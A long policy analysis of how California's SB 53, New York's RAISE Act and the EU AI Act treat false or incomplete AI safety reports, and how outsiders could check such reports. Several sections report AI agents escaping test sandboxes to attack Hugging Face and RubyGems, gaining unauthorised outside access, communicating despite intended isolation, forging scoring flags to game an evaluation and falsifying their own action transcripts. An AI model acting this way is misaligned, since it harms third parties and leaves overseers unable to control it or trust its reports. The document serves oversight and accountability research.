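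SB 53 was written to cover claims like "Outside experts tested this model for biological risk before release," at least if "biological risk" here means weapons. If a large developer said this and no outsider had tested the model, it would have made a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. If it repeated the claim in its transparency report, it would also have failed to publish a compliant document.

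A claim that relies on tests of an earlier model is harder to judge. Hired attackers spent 3,526 hours testing the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but they worked with earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card and said that the newer model would probably not change the results much. A launch page that mentioned only the hours would be a half-truth, though OpenAI might argue that it had reasonably considered the versions equivalent.

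The slogan "our safest model yet" is probably too vague to violate either ban. Using it would be legally riskier if the company had just rated the model more dangerous than any before. But the company could reply that better safeguards made the model safer overall, which would be hard to disprove.

### Did OpenAI break its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the rating was warranted, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests.

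In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until the risks "are sufficiently minimized". A High rating in cybersecurity triggers several protections, including safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. These safeguards cover large-scale use inside the company, where the model may have access to OpenAI's own systems.

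The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring them whenever a model is rated High. Because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, the group concluded that OpenAI had broken the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as "confident in our compliance".

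OpenAI had put its defence in a note in the system card. It concedes there that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that every High cyber rating requires the safeguards for internal use. It says it meant that they are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. That policy is reasonable, because a model that can hack but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to escape or to sabotage months of research.

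It is less convincing as an account of what the framework already required. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, not in the card that came with it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project's reading also has some independent support from before the dispute. An April 2025 LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating. But the post qualified this with "probably", so at least one careful reader had found the wording unclear.

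Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for such autonomy and no threshold for how much would count. It relied on its own experts' judgement and on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already come first on benchmarks of autonomous work.

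The card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in an outside test of long, multi-stage cyberattacks. But it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could have carried out a long plan against OpenAI. Still, the company was less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It assumed High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but it did not assume long-range autonomy, even though it had no good way to rule that out either.

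To win a penalty, California would have to prove that OpenAI either failed to comply with its framework or made a misleading statement about complying. The table shows how much of each case is in dispute.

| Element | Contested? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is a large frontier developer | No. It says that it complies with SB 53, not that the law doesn't apply to it |
| OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally | Apparently not. The card describes a large-scale system for monitoring internal use of Codex |
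| The framework required misalignment safeguards for a model like this | Yes. This is the main dispute |
| The model had long-range autonomy | Yes, but this matters only if OpenAI's reading is right |
| OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards | Largely conceded. The card says that its monitoring checked actions only afterwards and would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report |
| OpenAI made a materially false or misleading statement about compliance | Yes. OpenAI stands by its claim that it complied |
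| The statement was made in good faith and was reasonable | Likely to be contested, but relevant only to the charge of a misleading statement |

The non-compliance charge is stronger. SB 53 makes an exception for honest and reasonable statements but not for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it believed its reading of the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they hesitate to impose penalties under unclear rules, and SB 53 does not specify which approach applies to a framework.

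The charge of a misleading statement is weaker because OpenAI was fairly open. Readers of that part of the card could learn that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate for this purpose and why the company thought it needed nothing more. If OpenAI had written only "we applied every safeguard our framework requires", accusing it of misleading people would have been easier, but outsiders would have had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

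OpenAI could also have avoided the problem by changing the framework, since SB 53 lets a company weaken its own rules if it publishes the new text and a reason. OpenAI called the note a clarification, but if a court considered it a material modification, the company would have had to publish a revised framework with a justification by about March 7.

California does not appear to have penalised anyone over the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws and concerns the Hugging Face attack.

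### Why California did not use SB 53 over the Hugging Face attack

The attack revived the dispute because the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI could no longer claim that its models lacked long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, also reported that several experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

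OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating, and the threshold's wording again left it room to defend the rating. Johnston noted that the threshold refers to unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and that the flaws the models exploited may not have been severe enough. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical cyber rating less than two months later, but that doesn't establish what it should have concluded about the earlier models in July. The article also describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, which was no longer quite right because SB 53 requires OpenAI to keep the promises in its framework until it changes them.

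The state had concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" helps explain why. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack counts as a catastrophe only if it does enormous damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and the developer was not testing for such behaviour.

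California could have argued that the promise of "constant oversight" in OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes was a statement about managing catastrophic risk, because the definition of that risk includes autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control. The state may have preferred the Unfair Competition Law because that law has no good-faith exception. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules. If OpenAI materially changes its framework in the process, it will have to justify the change publicly.

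### New York's version

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Assembly's version of the amending bill, *A. 9449*, copies California's thresholds, both bans and the good-faith exception almost word for word. A false statement about biological weapons can therefore break both laws, but neither law forbids a false benchmark score for an ordinary chatbot. The laws differ mostly in deadlines, penalties and supervision.

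| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
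| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general; no private lawsuits |
| Extra filing | None | Disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |

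A company that discovered an incident on January 4 would have until January 7 to tell New York and until January 19 to tell California. New York's shorter deadline leaves less time to prepare a self-serving account, but also less time to investigate, so early reports will probably contain more honest mistakes. Both states let companies file corrections, and the good-faith exception should protect a reasonable first account.

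Before the amendment, New York's maximum penalties were ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Even with the reduced penalties, ten violations could cost up to $28 million in New York, compared with $10 million in California.

In its disclosure statement, a large developer must tell a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services who owns it, where it operates and whom to contact. If the developer gives false information, the office can, after a hearing, fine it $1,000 for every day it fails to correct the error. Unlike the ban on misleading statements about risk, this rule has no good-faith exception.

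That office may be the most important difference. It can make rules and may consider additional requirements for reporting and publication, so New York might be able to make companies publish details such as the dates of their tests without passing another law. California's law gives no agency a similar general power over the contents of transparency reports. New York is also preparing to enforce its law. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and large developers have to register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

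The reports that both laws require may also become evidence in other cases, even if neither attorney general ever sues under the new laws. Pao and colleagues give the example of a company whose transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. If the chief executive tells investors that the system covers everything customers build on those models, the investors could use the report to argue that the executive misled them.

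### Could Washington override both laws?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would replace conflicting state rules. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* warns that New York's law may face federal opposition under the order.

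The order did not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that. A court could strike down SB 53 or the RAISE Act, for example on free-speech grounds, and a federal agency could override them if Congress had given it the power. Congress probably has not given the FCC such power over AI developers' safety reports. Until a court or agency acts, companies still have to comply.

Congress could override both state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Constitution would give a federal law priority over New York's. But Congress has been reluctant so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. For incident reports, both state laws allow state officials to let companies follow an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead. Neither law extends this option to the bans on misleading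 statements.

The idea of an override returned in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic, which had supported SB 53 a year earlier, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

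A federal law that displaced only state rules on catastrophic risk would remove the bans on false safety statements in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but California could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law over claims that mislead customers. If it displaced every state law "relating to" AI models, companies would argue that it barred those suits too. Congress could enact a federal ban to replace the state ones. Without one, a developer that falsified a biological-risk result in a system card might face enforcement only by the FTC.

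## What can the European Union do about false or incomplete reports?

A company that misleads EU officials about how it tested a model risks a far larger fine than California's or New York's frontier AI laws allow. But the EU's AI Act mostly regulates what developers tell officials in confidence, so it may not cover a false claim on a launch page.

### What developers owe the AI Office

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's text, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They don't have to publish any of this, only a summary of the content used for training.

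Developers have more duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm in the EU. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, requires the developer to evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

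### The safety report

The Act leaves open how a company should show that it has done all this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details. It is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a "Model Report" on each model with systemic risk, explaining:

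- how it developed the model, and how the model differs from its others
- which evaluations it ran, what they found, and what access and resources the testers had
- what independent outside testers reported or, if there were none, why not
- which safeguards it added
- why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and under what conditions that would no longer be true

For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the testers' inputs and the model's outputs. Five samples help an official understand a test, but they are too few to confirm its result. If a company claimed that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests and the real figure was 90%, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five samples showed refusals. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and with 50, the chance of seeing only refusals would fall to about 0.5%.

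The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the EU market. The company can take up to 15 more working days if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith, but it must immediately send an interim report explaining why it thinks the risks are acceptable. It must also update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds, for example because later training made the model refuse less.

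The public sees much less. Signatories promise to publish a summary of the report, but only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

### Who signed the Code

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter in 2025, which is consistent with its later fight in California against disclosing training data. Meta is the best-known developer that did not sign any chapter.

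Meta still has to obey the Act, and under Article 55 it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Christoph notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and has told other companies to expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, though the Act doesn't specify whether a broken commitment should increase the fine.

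The EU cannot fine a company just for breaking a promise in the Code. EU law is weaker on this point than California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a company that ignores the Code can hardly use it as proof that it complies with the Act.

### From a question to a fine

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It prefers to start with informal talks, according to its FAQ page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, but it can use its formal powers if those are not enough. Suppose a developer told the AI Office that 12 outside biologists tested its model, and an official suspects there were only three.

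The Commission can request the contracts and test results under Article 91. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The company is fully responsible for any errors, even if its lawyers write the reply.

Under *Article 92*, if the reply is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission's July procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the weights. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. These evaluators would be much more independent than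 the outside testers OpenAI hires, whose publications OpenAI reviews. Their work could expose a misreported refusal rate, but no test of the model can reveal how many biologists examined it, so the Commission needs the documents to check that.

*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a company to comply with its documentation duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It does not mention correcting a system card. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that these powers are also limited because a company can say it has shut a model down and is now using a different one (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act.

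Finally, *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% is higher for any developer with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. Article 101 sets the same cap for failing to provide information, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for this.

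### Fines for a misleading reply

Article 101 allows fines on four grounds: breaking the relevant rules of the Act, failing to answer a request for information or supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access to a model. The Commission could therefore fine the developer in the example for writing "12" in its reply, even if the model was safe and three biologists were enough. It would not have to show that anyone relied on the number or was harmed by it.

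It would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The company was probably negligent if an employee copied the 12 from an old plan without checking it, but probably not if the company checked carefully and a contractor had falsified the records. In practice, this may work much like SB 53's good-faith exception.

It is less clear whether this ground covers information that nobody formally requested. Article 91 mentions the fine only in connection with requests, so a company could argue that an error in a Model Report it sent under the Code isn't covered. The Commission can avoid this argument by formally requesting the report. A report that misdescribes the testing may also be evidence that the company broke Article 53 or 55, which is a separate ground for a fine.

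Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

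Staffing is a more practical limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Christoph cites a report recommending at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's record with social media suggests that fines will take time. It opened a case against X within months of getting similar powers over large platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

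### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By late August, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Soares, the Commission asked how they secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. It also pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

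In October, attention turned to the summer's escapes from test environments. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests matter because a misleading answer to one can clearly lead to a fine, whereas it is doubtful that a misleading document volunteered by a company can.

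On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission has not confirmed this. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The reported investigations seem to be about how the companies assessed and contained risks, so they would involve misreporting only if the companies had also misled the Commission.

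In another incident, in May, OpenAI's agents infiltrated RubyGems, a site for sharing software. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents had only sought internet access for "harmless tasks". In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

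That may or may not have been a violation. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents, but Euractiv notes that it is unclear how serious an incident has to be. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so the answer also depends on when OpenAI found out. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required that report, but may not require reports of similar incidents in future.

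### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, in which case the companies may not have to defend it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release more generally. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The exemption also has a policy reason, since researchers need to be able to build and study a risky prototype without first meeting every requirement for a commercial product.

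The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this because it explicitly covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

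Article 2(8) also does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents broke into real companies. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that description well.

The Commission's reading is easier to defend if the company later releases the model. The model is then clearly a general-purpose model under the Act, and the word "development" in Article 55 would mean very little if the developer could ignore everything that happened before release. If the company abandons the model, the lawyers have the better argument, because the model may never have legally been a general-purpose model. This would leave a gap in the law for dangerous experiments, but courts may want legislators to close it.

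However, the exemption is a poor defence against a charge of misreporting. Article 53 requires a company to document how it tested a model that is now on the market, and most of those tests will have taken place before release. If the company invents some of that testing, the false document still concerns a released product.

### If the public statement is false but the report is accurate

Of the four sample statements, these powers best fit "Outside experts tested this model for biological risk before release." The AI Office can ask for the testers' reports and contracts, and a signatory's Model Report should already describe outside testing. A company that repeats a false claim in reply to a formal request can be fined.

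"Trained only on licensed data" is the easiest false public statement for the EU to act against. A developer that made this claim in its summary of training content would probably breach Article 53, because the article requires that summary. The same claim in an advertisement would not breach the article if the summary was accurate.

A company that claims its model "scored second on a public leaderboard" may have to submit the underlying results to the AI Office. If it submits an experimental version's score as the released model's, its reply is misleading. The company must also give accurate information to the businesses that build on its model, and they can complain to the Commission if it doesn't, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. The slogan "our safest model yet" is still too vague, although the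 AI Office could ask which test results the company based it on.

Suppose the developer correctly tells the AI Office that three outside biologists tested its model, but claims on its launch page that 12 did. None of the four grounds in Article 101 mentions public statements, so the Commission probably could not fine the company for the launch page alone. National consumer authorities might act under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading advertising to consumers. But they would have to discover the discrepancy, and the accurate number is in a report that the AI Office generally must keep confidential where it contains trade secrets. In California, by contrast, the launch page could violate SB 53.

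## How could anyone find out that a report is false?

An AI developer usually holds most of the evidence that could contradict its report. It has the training data, the test logs, the contracts with outside testers and, for a closed model, the only copy of the weights. Outsiders can still repeat the company's tests, examine its evidence if invited, hear from an employee or seek evidence through the courts. Researchers are also developing ways for a company to prove some of its claims without revealing its secrets.

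### Repeating the test

Anyone can put a benchmark's questions to a public chatbot and compare the results with the published score. This works best if the weights are public, as they are for Llama 4 Maverick. Its downloadable version soon turned out to rank far below the advertised one. With a closed model, the tester depends on the developer's servers. South, Camuto and colleagues point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) that repeating a benchmark this way can be costly or impossible, so users have to take the developer's results at face value.

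Small tests can also mislead by chance. Suppose a company claims that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. A tester sends 100 such requests, and the model answers three. The measured refusal rate is 97%, but a model with a true rate of 99% would do at least this badly about 8% of the time. If the tester sends 1,000 requests and the model answers 30, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, because a model with a true rate of 99% would do at least this badly less than one time in a million.

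Even then, the company may have told the truth about the version it tested. Providers can replace a model with a cheaper one, compress it to save computing power or return stored answers, and *NanoZK* (2026) notes that customers have no cryptographic way to detect this. Safeguards can also make a false claim look true. Suppose a company claims that its model alone refuses 99% of dangerous requests, when it refuses only 90%. If a separate filter blocks most of the rest, an outsider might measure 99% and wrongly confirm the claim. A developer could remove much of this doubt by keeping the tested version available under a fixed name and publishing the exact test settings.

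Repeating a test doesn't show how many biologists took part in the original. Tests are also a poor way to check what a model was trained on. A model that can recite a newspaper article probably learned from a copy of it, but that copy could have come from another website. The model may also have trained on articles it can't recite.

### Six days inside OpenAI

An auditor with internal access can examine the original test. The best example so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face attack rather than a system card. Auditors would need similar access to check a card's description of a test.

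Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their raw chains of thought. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

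The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers. One of the investigators recalls in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that OpenAI itself revealed some key facts in a conference talk about a week after the investigation began. But METR could draw on transcripts that OpenAI had not released, and OpenAI used the findings in its own report.

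Some of the findings show how a test result could be wrong even if nobody at the company lied. An agent had to submit a secret code, called a flag, to prove that it had hacked its target, but the agents worked out how to generate flags without hacking anything. Many did not use this trick because they thought the scorer would also check their transcripts for how they got the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had no such check, so the trick would have worked. A company that published a hacking score from such a test could greatly overstate its model's ability, and only somebody with the transcripts could tell.

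The agents also falsified some of the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for any future auditor, since a company could in good faith hand over complete logs that its own model had altered.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Several important subjects were therefore out of scope:

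- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective
- how far agents later got into OpenAI's own systems
- whether they had used the same board to attack anyone else
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

METR could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data, although OpenAI repeatedly gave them more. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a sensible check, and auditors could use it on a company's test records.

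The investigators had far too much material to read. If each transcript contained just a million tokens (about 750,000 words), one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and about 65,000 hours for all of them, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Many transcripts were longer. METR therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately false. Greenblatt called the work a "slop-vestigation", and TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) observes that the same company made the tool, was the subject of the investigation and funded it.

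OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement while drafting and editing. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a LessWrong post of the report, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested making this compulsory for serious incidents.

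That arrangement would be better, because investigators who need an invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Still, METR's limited investigation was much more useful than none. METR wants deeper investigations, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

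### What can employees report?

Employees may know what their company believed when it made a statement. If a company advertises "our safest model yet" after its safety staff concluded the opposite, one of them can tell an investigator which messages to ask for.

SB 53 gives such employees some protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a suspected violation of the law to the government or a superior, and that the company may not retaliate. Violations include materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right. Staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report other legal violations, so it should cover an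 engineer who tells the attorney general that the claim "trained only on licensed data" is false advertising.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and inform the board every quarter. This could produce useful evidence, because a director who had read a warning that a safety claim was false would have trouble arguing later that the company had made the claim in good faith.

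However, the law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. Legislators removed protection for evaluators at the last minute, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, and a non-disclosure agreement can forbid them to take their concerns to a regulator or the public. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. This gap is serious because a biologist who finds their own test misdescribed in a system card is one of the few people who can be certain that the card is wrong. OpenAI's published contract terms allow testers to disclose what a law or court requires, but no law requires a tester to volunteer a tip.

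A company that retaliates faces a state fine of at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a developer with more than $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, and the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But a lawsuit takes time, and an employee who wins may still struggle to find another job in a small industry.

The law also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, according to the summary included with the text of SB 53. This helps protect the employees, but it also means that customers may never learn about a well-founded complaint unless the attorney general acts on it.

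### What did California's subpoenas produce?

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. An attorney general can use one without the company's permission and does not have to let the company edit the results. But investigators must know what to ask for, and the company can dispute a request or black out parts of what it hands over.

The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving" blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The office says these messages described selected incidents in general terms, and that the company refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. No court appears to have decided who is right.

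The state says its inquiry led OpenAI to admit more than 80 losses of control, but not to give the details of each case.

If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI gave California, a state with legal powers, much less than it had given three invited researchers, who saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts. One obvious reason for a company to do this is that METR had agreed to limits on its questions and to OpenAI's redactions, whereas California could use in court whatever it received. OpenAI may also have had legitimate security reasons for withholding some details.

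Now that California has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents, and its lawyers can question employees under oath. That gives it a much better chance of learning what the company knew, though probably not soon. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine a company for a misleading reply, but it too depends on company records to check who tested the model and when.

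### Proving what a model learned from

A developer could make its claims easier to check by creating evidence during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the term "proof of training data" for any method by which a developer can convince a verifier of what data produced a model. A basic version, which builds on a scheme described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), works like this:

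1. During training, the developer records its settings and the order of the data, and saves a checkpoint of the weights at regular intervals.
2. It commits to these records by handing over a hash of each one. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, so the developer can't substitute different data later.
3. The verifier picks some of the intervals, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and repeats the training on the declared data.
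4. If the result closely matches the next checkpoint, the declared data probably accounts for what the model learned in that interval.

The verifier can catch extensive cheating without repeating much of the training. If it checks each training step with a probability of 1%, a developer that used undeclared data in *k* steps goes undetected with probability 0.99ᵏ, which is 37% for 100 steps and 5% for 300. A developer that used such data in only one step would go undetected 99% of the time. One step can include all the questions in a small benchmark, although a model trained on them only once may not memorise them.

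Saving and comparing full copies of a large model is expensive. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a less expensive system, which stores a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, along with hashes of the data, in a chain of signed records. A program that runs alongside the training repeats about 1% of the steps. To keep the fingerprint unchanged, a cheater would have to alter a great many weights, which makes the cheating easier to catch when a step is repeated. In the experiments, the system caught nearly all additions, removals and substitutions of data that were large enough to matter. Earlier statistical methods, which rely on a model's tendency to fit recently seen data unusually well, could not reliably detect added data.

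With a model of 2 billion weights, the system made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. If the same slowdown applied to a $160 million training run, roughly the price of reaching SB 53's computing threshold, it would add about $30 million, which a large developer could afford. But Liu and Sharma measured the slowdown over only 100 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, so the percentage may not hold for the largest models.

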